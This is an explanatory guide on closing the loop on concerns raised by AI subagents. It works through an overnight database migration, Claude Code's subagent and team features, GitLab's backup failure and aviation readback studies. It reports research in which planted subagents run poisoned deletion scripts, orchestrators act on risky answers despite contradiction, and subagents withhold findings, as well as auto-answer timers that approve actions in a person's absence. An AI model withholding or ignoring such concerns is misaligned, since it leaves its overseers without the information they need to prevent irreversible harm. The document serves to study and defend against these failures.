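# How to acknowledge, track and close concerns raised by AI subagents

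## What it means to close the loop on an agent's concern

An AI agent working for another agent sometimes notices a problem it has no authority to fix. It can report the problem upward, but reporting alone doesn't fix it. Closing the loop means tracking the report until someone with enough authority has decided what to do and someone has checked that the decision worked. Hospitals, airlines and factories have routines for this among people. Such routines are newer for AI agents, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) described the governance of these systems as a field without established standards.

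### Who works for whom

Reid and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often to reach a specified goal. The agents discussed here combine a large language model with ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and a way to exchange messages. When an organisation runs several agents on one job, it often has one of them, the orchestrator, divide the work among subagents.

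An orchestrator receives little of the information its subagents work with. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only a summary, according to Anthropic's *创建自定义 subagents*, the Chinese edition of its guide to custom subagents. This keeps logs and search results out of the main conversation, but it also means the orchestrator effectively has no information about anything the subagent leaves out of the summary.

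A delegation chain starts with a person. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, treats delegation as a contractual relation in which a human gives authority to an agent, and the agent may pass portions of it to another agent. A portion can be as narrow as permission to read a database but not change it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that responsibility in such chains can become so diffuse that nobody can tell who was at fault. To prevent this, one person whom everyone in the chain can identify must stay accountable for the outcome, including the parts that person never saw.

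### Forty minutes in the night

Suppose a company is moving its customer database to a new system overnight. The engineer in charge approves the plan in the evening and goes to bed with her phone on. An orchestrator runs the plan with eight subagents. Six copy tables to the new system, one tests the backup by trying to restore it, and one handles the clean-up and is scheduled to finish by deleting the old tables at 02:40. At 02:00 the backup subagent discovers that the backup will not restore.

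Nothing has gone wrong yet, and if the copies are perfect, nobody will need the backup. But if a fault turns up in the new tables after 02:40, the company will have neither the old tables nor a backup to go back to. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database among the irreversible tasks that need stricter controls than reversible ones. The backup subagent cannot settle the matter, because its authority covers testing but not the deletion. It can raise a concern, which is a report that something may be wrong and that someone with more authority should decide what to do.

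The definition includes "may be wrong" because the subagent could have tested the wrong file. The engineer could also know of another copy and let the deletion run. If she records that decision with her reason and her name, she has closed the loop, even though she didn't do what the subagent wanted.

An error message records that an operation failed ("restore command exited with an error"), while a concern explains what follows from the failure, for example that the old tables are the only other way to roll back and will be deleted at 02:40. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system for managing blood glucose in which an agent spells out its concerns. When the safety-checking agent's confidence in a recommendation falls below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it sends a caregiver agent the original recommendation, its specific worry, the confidence score and a more conservative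 alternative. The caregiver agent chooses one of the two recommendations or passes the question to a human clinician. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority, or to the next person when the first does not answer.

Unlike a status report on how the work is going, a concern often can't wait. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a main agent creates subagents as it needs them, and each subagent lists its "issues" in a report it files when it finishes, partly so that the next subagent knows what to avoid. If a subagent runs out of steps before filing, its work is lost. This is a sensible way to pass on experience but a poor way to stop a deletion. If the backup subagent has other checks to run and finishes at 02:55, its finding reaches the orchestrator fifteen minutes after the old tables were deleted.

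A concern differs from a request for permission in what happens when nobody answers. An agent that asks "may I delete these files?" and gets no reply will normally not delete them, so an unanswered request causes delay. If nobody answers a concern about somebody else's action, the action goes ahead. Software that tracks agents has not always provided for this case. Anthropic's *agent view*, a Claude Code screen for background sessions, groups them under "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". The backup subagent fits these groups awkwardly because it can continue its own work but still needs someone to act before 02:40.

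### Open and closed loops

In an open loop, the sender sends a message and assumes that someone received it and acted on it. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost data in 2017 partly because its backup alerts worked this way. On January 31, an engineer trying to repair a standby database wiped the directory of the live one by mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the team then found the backup storage empty. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. Each error triggered an email to the staff, but the receiving mail server rejected those emails because they lacked the sender authentication it required. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

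The automated job had detected the fault and reported it, but it had no second way to report and no means of noticing that nobody replied. According to the postmortem, nobody tested the backups regularly because the procedure had no owner. In its first account, published the day after the accident, GitLab (2017) conceded that of five backup or replication techniques, none was both in place and reliable. The company recovered using a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take by hand about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated test. GitLab now has a written policy that covers monitoring its backups and validating restores.

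*Should the existing science of teams be applied to fluid teams?*, a study of healthcare teams, describes closed-loop communication as taking specific steps to send information and then confirming that the other person received it and interpreted it correctly. In *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma*, Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues (2023) go further and have the recipient confirm both that they understood and that they completed the task. A loop can therefore be called closed either when the message is understood or when the task is done. A concern about a deletion should stay open until the task is done, because understanding the warning does not make the old tables any safer.

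### Four answers that sound alike

At 02:01, the backup subagent tells the orchestrator that the backup will not restore and that the old tables will be deleted at 02:40. The orchestrator replies "Got it," which could mean any of four things.

A receipt shows only that the concern arrived, and software can issue one even if nobody reads the message. Alexandrino and colleagues compare this to WhatsApp, whose marks for sent, received and seen messages are not evidence of understanding. The orchestrator may have the whole message in its context and still misread it as a complaint about a flaky test that can wait until the copying is done.

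An acknowledgement can mean "I understood it." Reid and colleagues caution that when they write that an agent "plans", they mean only that its output resembles what we would call planning in a person, and "understood" needs the same care. The usable evidence is that the orchestrator can state what the subagent meant, which is why aviation has the receiver repeat the content of a message (a readback). A bare "yes" gives no such evidence, and *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, an observational study of trauma teams, did not count one as a readback. Even if the orchestrator correctly replies that there will be no way back after 02:40, it may assume that the clean-up subagent will hold off when that subagent has never seen the message.

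When the orchestrator replies "I will deal with it", the concern has an owner, the one named party responsible for it at that moment. The orchestrator promises to stop the deletion, but then six copying subagents report in, it turns to their results, and 02:40 passes before it acts. A promise like this also loses its value quickly. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran orchestrators on tasks in which one of four subagents had a risky goal. Where all four had answered and evidence against the risky answer had come in, the risk later spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

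*It is dealt with.* The deletion has been canceled, and someone has checked the schedule to confirm it. Only this one of the four justifies closing the concern, and that judgment can also be wrong. For example, the orchestrator might order a fresh backup, see the job finish without an error and let the deletion run, even though nobody has tried to restore the new backup either.

*Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care* found that players in a training game for healthcare teams usually confirmed requests in chat but did not always report back when the task was complete. The game may have encouraged this, because finished tasks stayed visible on the screen. For agents, a shared display can replace the completion report only if the agent that raised the concern can see it. The heads of nursing and allied health professions in *Forwarding information and communication within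 collaboratives* mostly ask staff whether they have read and understood what they received. Some also observe clinical practice or check patient records to see whether staff apply the information, because a person can truthfully say they have understood something and still not act on it.

### Three ways to end badly

A concern lapses when it ends without a decision because nobody acted on it. In the migration, the message might sit in a queue that the orchestrator reads only between tasks, or it might never leave the subagent. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts 22.0% of the issues it classified under orchestration and execution, which includes failed handoffs between agents. One practitioner, for example, complained that a "sub-agent could not correctly transfer to root agent". Closing the loop cannot help if the subagent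 never raises the concern. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because of sycophancy and a trained bias towards following instructions.

A concern can also get an answer but no action. Either the answer was only "noted" and the concern has still lapsed, or the answer was a decision that nobody carried out. A system that counts replies will score both as successes. The nearest measurement for AI agents again comes from Mao and colleagues. Across 16 combinations of orchestrator and surrounding software, the orchestrator acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases on average even when another subagent contradicted it, and in 48.0% in the best combination. The researchers planted the risky subagent, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary subagents give risky answers. The contradiction also reached the orchestrator as one opinion among several,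 with no label marking it as a concern that needed a decision, and a labelled concern might well fare better. Still, the 72% figure is a reason not to assume that an orchestrator will do the right thing once it has the right information.

False closure, in which somebody marks a concern closed while the problem remains, is the hardest ending to notice. The untested second backup is an example. Mao and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks for more disk space, and a subagent runs a poisoned cleaning script that deletes every cache directory. Another subagent checks only after the deletion, and the task ends as a success. False closure does more damage than silence in one respect, because silence can still make somebody uneasy, whereas a closed concern gives nobody a reason to look again.

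### What has to be in place before 02:00

Most of the work of preventing these endings comes before anything goes wrong. First, someone has to find the gaps by tracing the path a message would take from the backup subagent to the sleeping engineer and asking at each step what happens if it stops there. Then, whoever receives a concern has to acknowledge it in a way that exposes any misreading. If no acknowledgement comes, or if it shows a misreading, the subagent has to repeat the concern and, before long, escalate it past the orchestrator.

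The concern also needs a response deadline, the latest time at which an answer can still prevent the harm. In the migration, that is some minutes before 02:40, because cancelling the deletion takes time. Toyota's andon rule, a well-known example, requires a team leader to answer a worker's call before the work cycle ends. If the deadline passes without an answer, a hold blocks the deletion until there is a decision. There must also be enough responders, the people or agents whose duty is to answer, to meet these deadlines for all the concerns that eight or eight hundred subagents will raise in a night.

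The record of the concern and how it was handled has to be kept somewhere that outlasts the subagents, which may shut down within minutes of finishing. A responder has to make a decision and tell the agent that raised the concern, partly because that agent may be the only one able to see that the decision rests on a misunderstanding. Finally, some days later, a person audits some of the concerns marked "closed", including this one, which they check by trying to restore the backup.

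## Finding where a concern can be lost in an agent system

Tracing the report of the failed restore from the backup subagent to the sleeping engineer means recording, at each handover, who learns of the concern, what information is lost and what happens if nobody replies.

It also helps to work backward, by listing everything that could make the engineer's phone ring that night. If only server alarms are on the list, no agent can wake her, however well the agents pass the concern among themselves.

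The answers depend on the product and often on its version. Claude Code is the main example here because Anthropic documents it in detail. Where no version number appears, the behaviour is as Anthropic described it in October 2026, when its subagent guide mentioned releases up to 2.1.314.

### From the subagent to the orchestrator

Suppose the engineer runs the migration in a Claude Code session, with the main conversation as orchestrator. The first place a concern can be lost is the task message. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent doesn't receive the conversation so far and works from a task message that the orchestrator writes. If that message reads "check that last night's backup restores", it leaves out that another agent will delete the old tables at 02:40, so the subagent will report a failed restore without the consequence or the deadline. The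 orchestrator can prevent this by adding a sentence to the task message about what depends on the result and when. An operator can also put a general rule about failed restores in the project's standing instructions, which most subagents load, though the two built-in agents for exploring code and planning do not.

The subagent also cannot ask the engineer directly. Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool puts a multiple-choice question on the user's screen, but no subagent can use it, even one whose definition lists it. When a background subagent attempts something that needs approval, a permission prompt does appear in the main session with the subagent's name on it. But these prompts cover only the subagent's own actions, and the concern here is about somebody else's. The engineer could therefore see a request to run a harmless test script and nothing about the useless backup.

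Background subagents keep a tool for sending messages and can use it to message the main conversation. However, Claude Code gives a subagent the list of addresses only if at least one other agent in the session has a name. A subagent without the list may never try to message the main conversation. Its concern then has to wait for its final report, which reaches the orchestrator as a notification in a later turn.

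Claude Code marks the notification as an automated event so that the orchestrator doesn't take it for a message from the user. When a report returns directly as a subagent's result, Claude Code puts a header above it, warning that any instructions or claims of approval inside are the subagent's own words and carry no authority from the user. These labels are sensible, since a subagent may have read a web page with planted instructions, but they affect how a concern should be worded. The orchestrator is less likely to disregard a claim it can check, such as "The restore failed with this error, and the old tables are the only other copy", than an instruction without authority, such as "Cancel the 02:40 deletion".

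A similar precaution can cast doubt on a valid concern. Claude Code scans every final report and adds a warning line to any that mentions permission settings such as `bypassPermissions`. If a subagent correctly reports that the clean-up agent is running with its permission checks switched off, the orchestrator will read that concern beneath a line flagging the text as instruction-like. The scan doesn't remove or reword anything, so the orchestrator still receives the full concern.

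Some subagents fail before they can report. Until version 2.1.200, a subagent that hit a rate limit before writing any text could return an empty result, which an orchestrator might easily mistake for "nothing to report". Anthropic fixed this, and such a subagent now fails visibly. When a background subagent ends on an error, the orchestrator receives the error's name and the subagent's last output.

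### From the orchestrator to the engineer

Once the concern is in the orchestrator's context, whether the engineer hears about it depends on what the orchestrator passes on. Nesting makes a concern easier to lose. By default, a subagent can start its own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation, and in an interactive terminal session only the top-level subagent's summary comes back.

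A concern raised in the third layer must therefore pass through four handovers: to the second layer, the first layer, the orchestrator and the engineer. If each handover has an independent 90% chance of preserving a concern, about 66% of third-layer concerns (0.9⁴) reach the engineer. With only one layer of subagents, there are two handovers and 81% get through. The 90% is an assumption, but the example shows how losses that seem tolerable at each handover can add up to too much over the whole path.

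Adding a second route to the engineer helps more than improving any single step. Suppose the third-layer subagent can also write directly to a queue that pages her, and this works nine times in ten. She then misses a concern only when both routes fail, which happens in 0.34 × 0.1, or about 3%, of cases. The gain shrinks if one fault can disable both routes. GitLab's backup alerts all went through the same mail server, so sending each one twice would not have helped.

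A concern that reaches the main session can still be lost if nobody is watching the screen. Anthropic tells developers who build on Claude Code that a request for approval can stay pending indefinitely, and suggests attaching a script that notifies someone by Slack, email or push message while Claude is waiting. Such a script could alert the engineer by phone, but it responds to approval requests, so it won't run if the orchestrator only mentions the failed restore in its running commentary. One way round this is to make the deletion command itself require approval. The clean-up subagent then has to ask, the script alerts the engineer, and the old tables stay in place if she sleeps through the alert.

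Tracing a concern also has to include checking whether an answer can get back to the agent that raised it. An orchestrator can normally resume a finished subagent with its history intact, but it can't resume the built-in exploring and planning agents, which run once and return no identifier. If the user stopped a subagent by hand, Claude Code at first blocks any message to it from the orchestrator. In these cases the answer can't reach the original agent, and a new subagent would have to check it without having seen the original evidence.

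### When the agents form a team

Claude Code also has an experimental mode, off by default, in which agents message one another directly. A lead session hands out work to teammates, each a full Claude Code session. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each agent has a mailbox file, and Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written the message to the recipient's file. If the write fails, the sender gets an error. A "sent" report therefore confirms only that the message reached the mailbox.

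A message between agents can be stopped in two ways. When Claude Code reads a mailbox, it removes entries that don't match the expected format and reports them as errors. In auto mode, the classifier that handles much of the action approval also reviews messages between agents and can block them. Anyone tracing a team in auto mode should check whether the sender is told about a block, because a subagent that believes it has reported a problem has no reason to try again.

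The mode has a plan-approval step, but the lead doesn't review the plan. A teammate started while the lead is in plan mode can only read until its plan is ready, and then it sends the lead a request for approval. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission prompts. But if the backup subagent writes in its plan that there will be no way back after 02:40, the plan still comes back approved, and both the subagent and anyone reading the log afterwards could conclude that somebody had considered the risk.

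The team's shared task list has the same gap as the agent view. Its tasks are pending, in progress or completed, so a teammate with an open concern about another agent's task has to rely on messages. Anthropic also warns that teammates sometimes forget to mark tasks as completed, which blocks dependent tasks, and that the lead may decide the team has finished while work remains. The lead's mistake is more dangerous for a concern, because a lead that has stopped looking for results may also have stopped looking for objections.

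Several of the listed limitations matter when the lead is the problem. Nobody can transfer the lead role to a teammate during a session. Teammates can message each other, but they can't approve a permission prompt or give consent on the user's behalf. If the lead misreads a concern, a teammate can get past the lead only if a person happens to be watching. When a session resumes, teammates that ran inside the lead's terminal do not come back, and the lead may still try to message them. The rows of idle teammates disappear from the screen 30 seconds after the whole team goes idle, although the agents are still running. Anthropic also fixed a case in which a teammate that died on an API error didn't report its failure to the lead.

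The operator can close some of these gaps with hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments. One runs when a teammate is about to go idle and another when an agent marks a task complete, and either can block that step and send the agent feedback. A hook could stop the clean-up task from being marked complete while a file of open concerns is not empty. But it would run after the deletion, so to prevent the deletion the operator would have to split the clean-up into a preparatory task and a deletion task that depends on it.

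### When nobody answers the question

In the summer of 2026, several coding tools could continue without the user's answer to a question. Before version 2.1.200, Claude Code did this by default when the user left an AskUserQuestion dialog alone. Thariq, the developer in charge of the tool, explained on Hacker News that the change was meant to help because questions had been blocking long jobs. He apologised for the rollout, which should have been optional and in the changelog. He also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", though some users had come to treat it as one. Version 2.1.200, released on 3 July according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), turned the behaviour off by default.

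Users can still turn the timer on. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that a dialog left idle for the chosen time continues with whichever option is selected at that moment. In the migration, the orchestrator might correctly ask the engineer whether to go ahead with the deletion even though the backup won't restore. If she has set the timer to five minutes and "go ahead" is the selected option, the deletion will be approved at about 02:07 while she is asleep.

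A user's bug report, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes a less visible version of the same fault in Cursor, another coding tool. When a question timed out, the agent received the same text as when a user deliberately skipped it, so it treated the silence as consent. The delay before the agent received this text ranged from about 44 seconds to about 3 hours. In one overnight session, the dialog stayed on the screen after the agent had received the "skip", so a returning user would have seen an open question that the agent had already moved past. These are one user's observations, but another user described the same problem in Cursor 3.7.19 in the thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*.

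OpenAI's Codex can also resolve a question by itself. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a post on a software vendor's blog, attributes this to an optional field that lets the surrounding program settle the question after a set time, 60 seconds in his example. On 31 July 2026 users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to disable this behaviour. Mercer's workaround is to instruct Codex to leave the field out, or to remove it with a script before the question goes through.

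The documentation of OpenClaw, another agent product, has a stricter rule that covers even answers a person really gave. When a user signals that a manual step such as signing in is done, the agent has to check the original target again, because the answer proves neither permission nor success. In the migration example, the agent would run another restore test before the deletion, even after an engineer said "I've fixed the backup."

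Software can also mistake automated events for human answers. Until version 2.1.183, Claude Code treated deliveries from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other software) as keyboard input, and in auto mode such a delivery could approve a pending action, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. A trace should therefore establish which inputs the software treats as coming from the engineer. The trace also needs repeating after updates, because a team relying on release notes would have missed the Claude Code timer, which arrived without a changelog entry.

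### Ending the route at a person

An escalation path can have no gaps and still lead only to other agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* lists as a common mistake relying on escalation between agents without defining a trigger that brings in a human. AWS rates the risk of leaving out the whole handoff practice as high.

An agent can escalate a task to another agent or to a human. Passing it to another agent is a routing decision, for work that needs skills the first agent lacks. Going to a human is a matter of judgement, for cases where the agent's confidence is low, the stakes are high or the permitted retries have run out. Confusing the two either overwhelms people with routine requests or sends serious decisions through automatic routing.

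The migration shows why high stakes should trigger an alert regardless of confidence. The backup subagent is sure there is a problem because it ran the restore and it failed. A rule that alerts the engineer only when confidence falls below some threshold would therefore never fire, and a retry rule would fire only after the subagent had spent part of its forty minutes repeating the test. A rule that reports any threat to an irreversible step would alert the engineer at 02:00.

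AWS also warns about agents that wait for each other. The orchestrator may wait for the backup subagent's final report while the subagent waits for a reply to its message, and each looks healthy on its own. AWS recommends a time limit on waiting and an automatic response when it expires, such as reassigning the task or notifying a person, because otherwise the wait continues until somebody notices. It also recommends a fixed format for handoffs between agents and points to protocols such as A2A (agent-to-agent), which give agents built on different software a shared vocabulary for the task, the work done and the reason for the handoff. A standard place for the reason makes an omission easier to detect, but the receiving agent still has to act on it.

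### How often agents withhold or ignore information

Documentation shows where a concern can get lost, but measuring how often this happens requires observing runs. The best-known taxonomy of such failures is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, in which expert annotators examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified fourteen types of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. The fourteen failures fall into three groups: faults in the system's design and instructions, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The two that matter most here are in the second group, and they occur when an agent withholds information that another needs and when an agent ignores information it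 receives.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, because capable members can still fail in a badly designed organisation. They also found that clearer role descriptions and different orchestration were not enough. The rates for individual failures differ between revisions of the MAST paper, so *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking handoffs between agents by fixed rules, leaves them out.

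*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the MAST definitions to conversations among three small open models. In some tasks, agents held private facts the others needed. An AI judge, using MAST's own instructions, found agents withholding information in 18.5% of conversations. After the researchers trained the models to collaborate better, the judge found that agents ignored their teammates' input less often, but the rate of withholding did not fall, at 18.7%.

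These models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than those in commercial products. An AI judge can also mislabel a conversation, so the figure is not an estimate for Claude Code or Codex. The distinction between the two failures still applies to those products, because improving how an orchestrator receives concerns may not improve how subagents raise them. An operator who improves the orchestrator's handling of concerns should still check the subagents' own logs to see how many findings were never raised as concerns.

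There is better data on concerns being ignored, though it comes from a related setting. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in which several agents debated an answer over multiple rounds. In 94.9% of the 3,211 debates that went past the first round and ended wrong, the agents failed to recover from a mistake or to take up a correction. That figure proves little alone, because a debate that ended wrong has by definition failed to correct itself, so the comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but failures to recover appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. Agents settled on an answer too early in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones.

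The backup subagent is like a correct minority in such a debate, because it reports a problem while seven other agents report that everything is fine. Pitre and colleagues found that going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and that the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Putting one agent in charge of the others made the group's answer more stable but did not reduce the overall failure rate. On questions that needed facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve those documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The parallel is loose, because a debate has no orchestrator collecting reports from separate jobs, but it suggests attaching the failed restore's log to the concern so that the orchestrator has evidence to consider and not only one report against seven.

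MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, as they do in the migration. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares it with systems whose agents work for different people or companies. In both, an agent may delegate work and then not use the result. Withholding information isn't always a failure between companies, though, because an agent may be right to keep its client's private data out of the conversation. If the backup belonged to an outside supplier, the trace would need to cover what the supplier's agent is allowed to disclose as well as what it noticed.

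*Maat* suggests that a program check each handover and reject any report that lacks a required field. Making "open concerns" a required field would catch a summary that doesn't mention concerns. It wouldn't catch a summary where the field is wrongly filled in with "none". To catch that, someone has to compare the report with the log of the agent that wrote it. Most of the losses in the table below show up only in this comparison.

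| Where the concern gets lost | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Task message | The subagent doesn't know what depends on its result | The report names a fault but gives no consequence or deadline |
| Subagent's silence | The subagent finds the problem and leaves it out | The finding is in its log but not in its report |
| Wait for the final report | The subagent doesn't use, or doesn't have, a way to interrupt | A long gap between the time of the finding and the time of the report |
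| Subagent's failure | An error or a step limit ends the run first | An empty or partial result, or a "failed" status that nobody follows up |
| Delivery | A filter blocks the message, or the software discards it as malformed | The sender's log has a message that the recipient's log lacks |
| Mailbox | The message arrives and the recipient does not act on it | "Sent", followed by no reply |
| Orchestrator's reading | The orchestrator reads the concern and carries on | The concern is in its context and its next actions are unchanged |
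| Summary between layers | A middle agent drops the concern | The lower agent's report has it and the upper agent's summary doesn't |
| Agents waiting for each other | Each expects the other to act | Every agent looks healthy while the job stands still |
| Screen with nobody there | The question or message waits for a person who is away | No human input after it appears |
| Automatic answer | A timer or a built-in rule answers in the person's place | An approval that comes at once, or exactly when a time limit runs out |
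| Return path | The agent that raised the concern has gone | A refused message, or an answer that nobody checks against the evidence |

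## Acknowledging a concern so that misunderstanding shows

A subagent can't tell from a bare "Got it" whether the orchestrator has misread its concern. Air traffic controllers have the same problem when they radio instructions to pilots. They have the pilot repeat the instruction so that they can hear a mistake in time to correct it.

### Instruction, readback, hearback, correction

The controller gives an instruction, for example to descend to 11,000 feet, and the pilot reads it back. The controller compares the readback with the intended instruction, a check called the hearback. If the two differ, the controller corrects the pilot and listens again. A pilot who answers "one zero thousand" has made a readback error, and a controller who doesn't correct it has made a hearback error. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) points out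 that nobody on the ground then knows whether the pilot misspoke or is about to fly to the wrong altitude.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, requires crews to read back the safety-related parts of what they hear. These include route clearances; any instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross, taxi on or backtrack on a runway; and the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, levels, headings and speeds. For other instructions, a crew may use any acknowledgement that clearly shows it has understood and will comply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks pilots in the air to read back altitudes, assigned headings and runways, and requires controllers to obtain a readback of any instruction to hold short of a runway.

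"Roger" means only that the speaker received the whole of the last transmission. "Wilco" adds that the speaker understands and will comply, but it doesn't repeat the instruction, so the controller can't check what the pilot heard. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) describes a crew that asked to fly directly to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", and one pilot heard "when able". The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller could not tell that the crew had taken a refusal for permission.

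Repeating a number without saying what it refers to can also fail to reveal a misunderstanding. In another of their cases, a controller told an aircraft to turn to a heading of 270, and the pilot replied that he was "leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought both numbers were headings, but the pilot meant altitudes and descended. The aircraft lost its required separation from other traffic.

### What the tapes recorded

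Earlier studies of control-room tapes found errors in fewer than 1% of messages. Cardosi and colleagues call that rate astonishingly low, but it meant nearly one readback error an hour on a single frequency. Controllers corrected 66% of the errors on average. They caught 89% in en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, 63% in the tower, 60% in approach control and 50% on the ground frequency.

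Readback error rates leave out misunderstandings by pilots who don't repeat the message. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 8,444 messages from 48 hours of tape and found 19 readback errors, of which controllers missed seven. But pilots answered 27% of the messages with "roger" or something similar, and another 7% with a click of the microphone. So in about a third of the exchanges, a pilot could misunderstand without being counted. An operator who measures how often agents misread concerns will have the same problem if some replies are only "noted".

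Cardosi and colleagues suggest that expectation explains many missed errors. More than 99% of readbacks are correct, so controllers expect a correct one and can hear it even when the readback is wrong. Pilots also hear what they expect. When a tower controller told one crew to change to runway 16 left, the pilot read back a landing on 16 right, the runway he had been expecting. A program can compare two job numbers without being influenced by expectation, which is a reason to give it that part of the hearback.

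Longer messages usually produced more errors. In en route control, pilots incorrectly read back or asked controllers to repeat 1–3% of clearances with up to four pieces of information, and 8% of those with five or more. These longer clearances made up 4% of messages but 26% of readback errors. Length made little difference in the tower, which Cardosi attributes to pilots often knowing the airport and being able to predict what the controller will tell them. A subagent's concern is closer to the en route case because the orchestrator isn't expecting it. This argues for one concern per message, even when a subagent has found several problems.

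### Why one study found that controllers missed 92%

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, found very different figures in about 52 hours of tape from five of the busiest US approach-control facilities. About 6% of readbacks contained an error, and controllers left 665 of the 723 errors (92%) uncorrected.

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers scored a readback. They counted it as faulty if the pilot left out a word such as "heading" or a digit of a speed, even when the controller could easily tell what the pilot meant. When they scored more loosely, the error rate fell to 1.3%. Controllers hardly ever corrected omissions, as the counts show:

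| Kind of error | Errors | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 461 | 8 | 2% |
| One thing said in place of another | 243 | 46 | 19% |
| Items in the wrong order | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| All errors | 723 | 58 | 8% |

Scoring doesn't explain everything. In 128 of the substitutions the pilot gave a wrong number, and controllers corrected only 38 of these, or 30%. That is half the rate Cardosi and colleagues report for approach control. One reason may be that Prinzo and colleagues sampled only busy periods. Another may be that controllers have a radar display, which can show them that an aircraft is doing the right thing even if its pilot said the wrong number. The tapes aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

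Here too, the share of faulty readbacks rose with message length, from 3.8% for messages on one topic to 6.1% for two, 8.5% for three and 25.7% for four, but only for aircraft on approach. A second tape study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), applied the strict scoring to en route control and found faults in 71% of pilots' replies. Only 4% of all replies had something wrong or out of order, and the rest of the faulty ones just left something out.

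Anyone who automates the hearback must first decide which omissions matter. Chen and colleagues, designing software to compare instructions with readbacks, tried a simple rule for instructions to hold short of a runway that raised an alert unless the pilot repeated both the instruction and the runway. About 10% of readbacks broke the rule, and the researchers judged that controllers wouldn't accept that many alerts. An acknowledgment of an agent's concern needs to repeat the action to be stopped and when that action will happen.

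Most uncorrected errors in aviation do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without authority) for every 163,000 errors that controllers fail to correct. The estimate is rough, since it assumes one readback error an hour on every tower frequency, day and night, but it reflects how many other defences an airport has, including radar, the view from the cockpit and a controller who is still watching. The migration has few such defences between a misread concern and the deletion at 02:40.

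### When the readback is right and the instruction is wrong

A pilot can correctly repeat an instruction that the controller gave by mistake, and the controller may still not notice the mistake. Cardosi and colleagues called this a Type II hearback error. They found 73 reports of it among 386 that pilots and controllers had sent to a confidential safety programme. People choose what to report, so the figure doesn't measure how often the error happens. In one case a controller gave a heading of 200 degrees when he meant 050, the pilot read back 200, and the controller didn't notice. In another the controller cleared an aircraft to flight level 240 (24,000 feet), "thinking all the time I had said FL280".

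Cardosi and colleagues propose that controllers check the pilot's readback against the flight strip, the controller's written note of the plan for each aircraft, because a controller who relies on memory may hear what he meant to say instead of what the pilot said. This check still depends on the note being right. One controller who issued the wrong altitude had also entered it in the aircraft's label on his display.

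A subagent can make the same mistake. Suppose the backup subagent means to name job 71, the deletion, but writes job 17, one of the copying jobs. The orchestrator pauses job 17 and reads back "job 17 paused". The readback matches the subagent's message, so the subagent will find the error only if it goes back to the schedule where it first saw the deletion.

### Two collisions

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM crew had just received its route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly after take-off but doesn't permit the take-off. The first officer read the route back and added, unclearly, that they were now at take-off or taking off. The controller answered "OK" and then told the crew to stand by. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that it was still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, so the KLM crew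 heard little beyond the "OK".

The readback confirmed the route, but the crew added a phrase that the controller took to mean KLM was in position. The controller replied "OK", which the captain could take as permission to take off. ICAO later restricted the words "take-off" to the take-off clearance itself, so that crews would not hear them in any other message.

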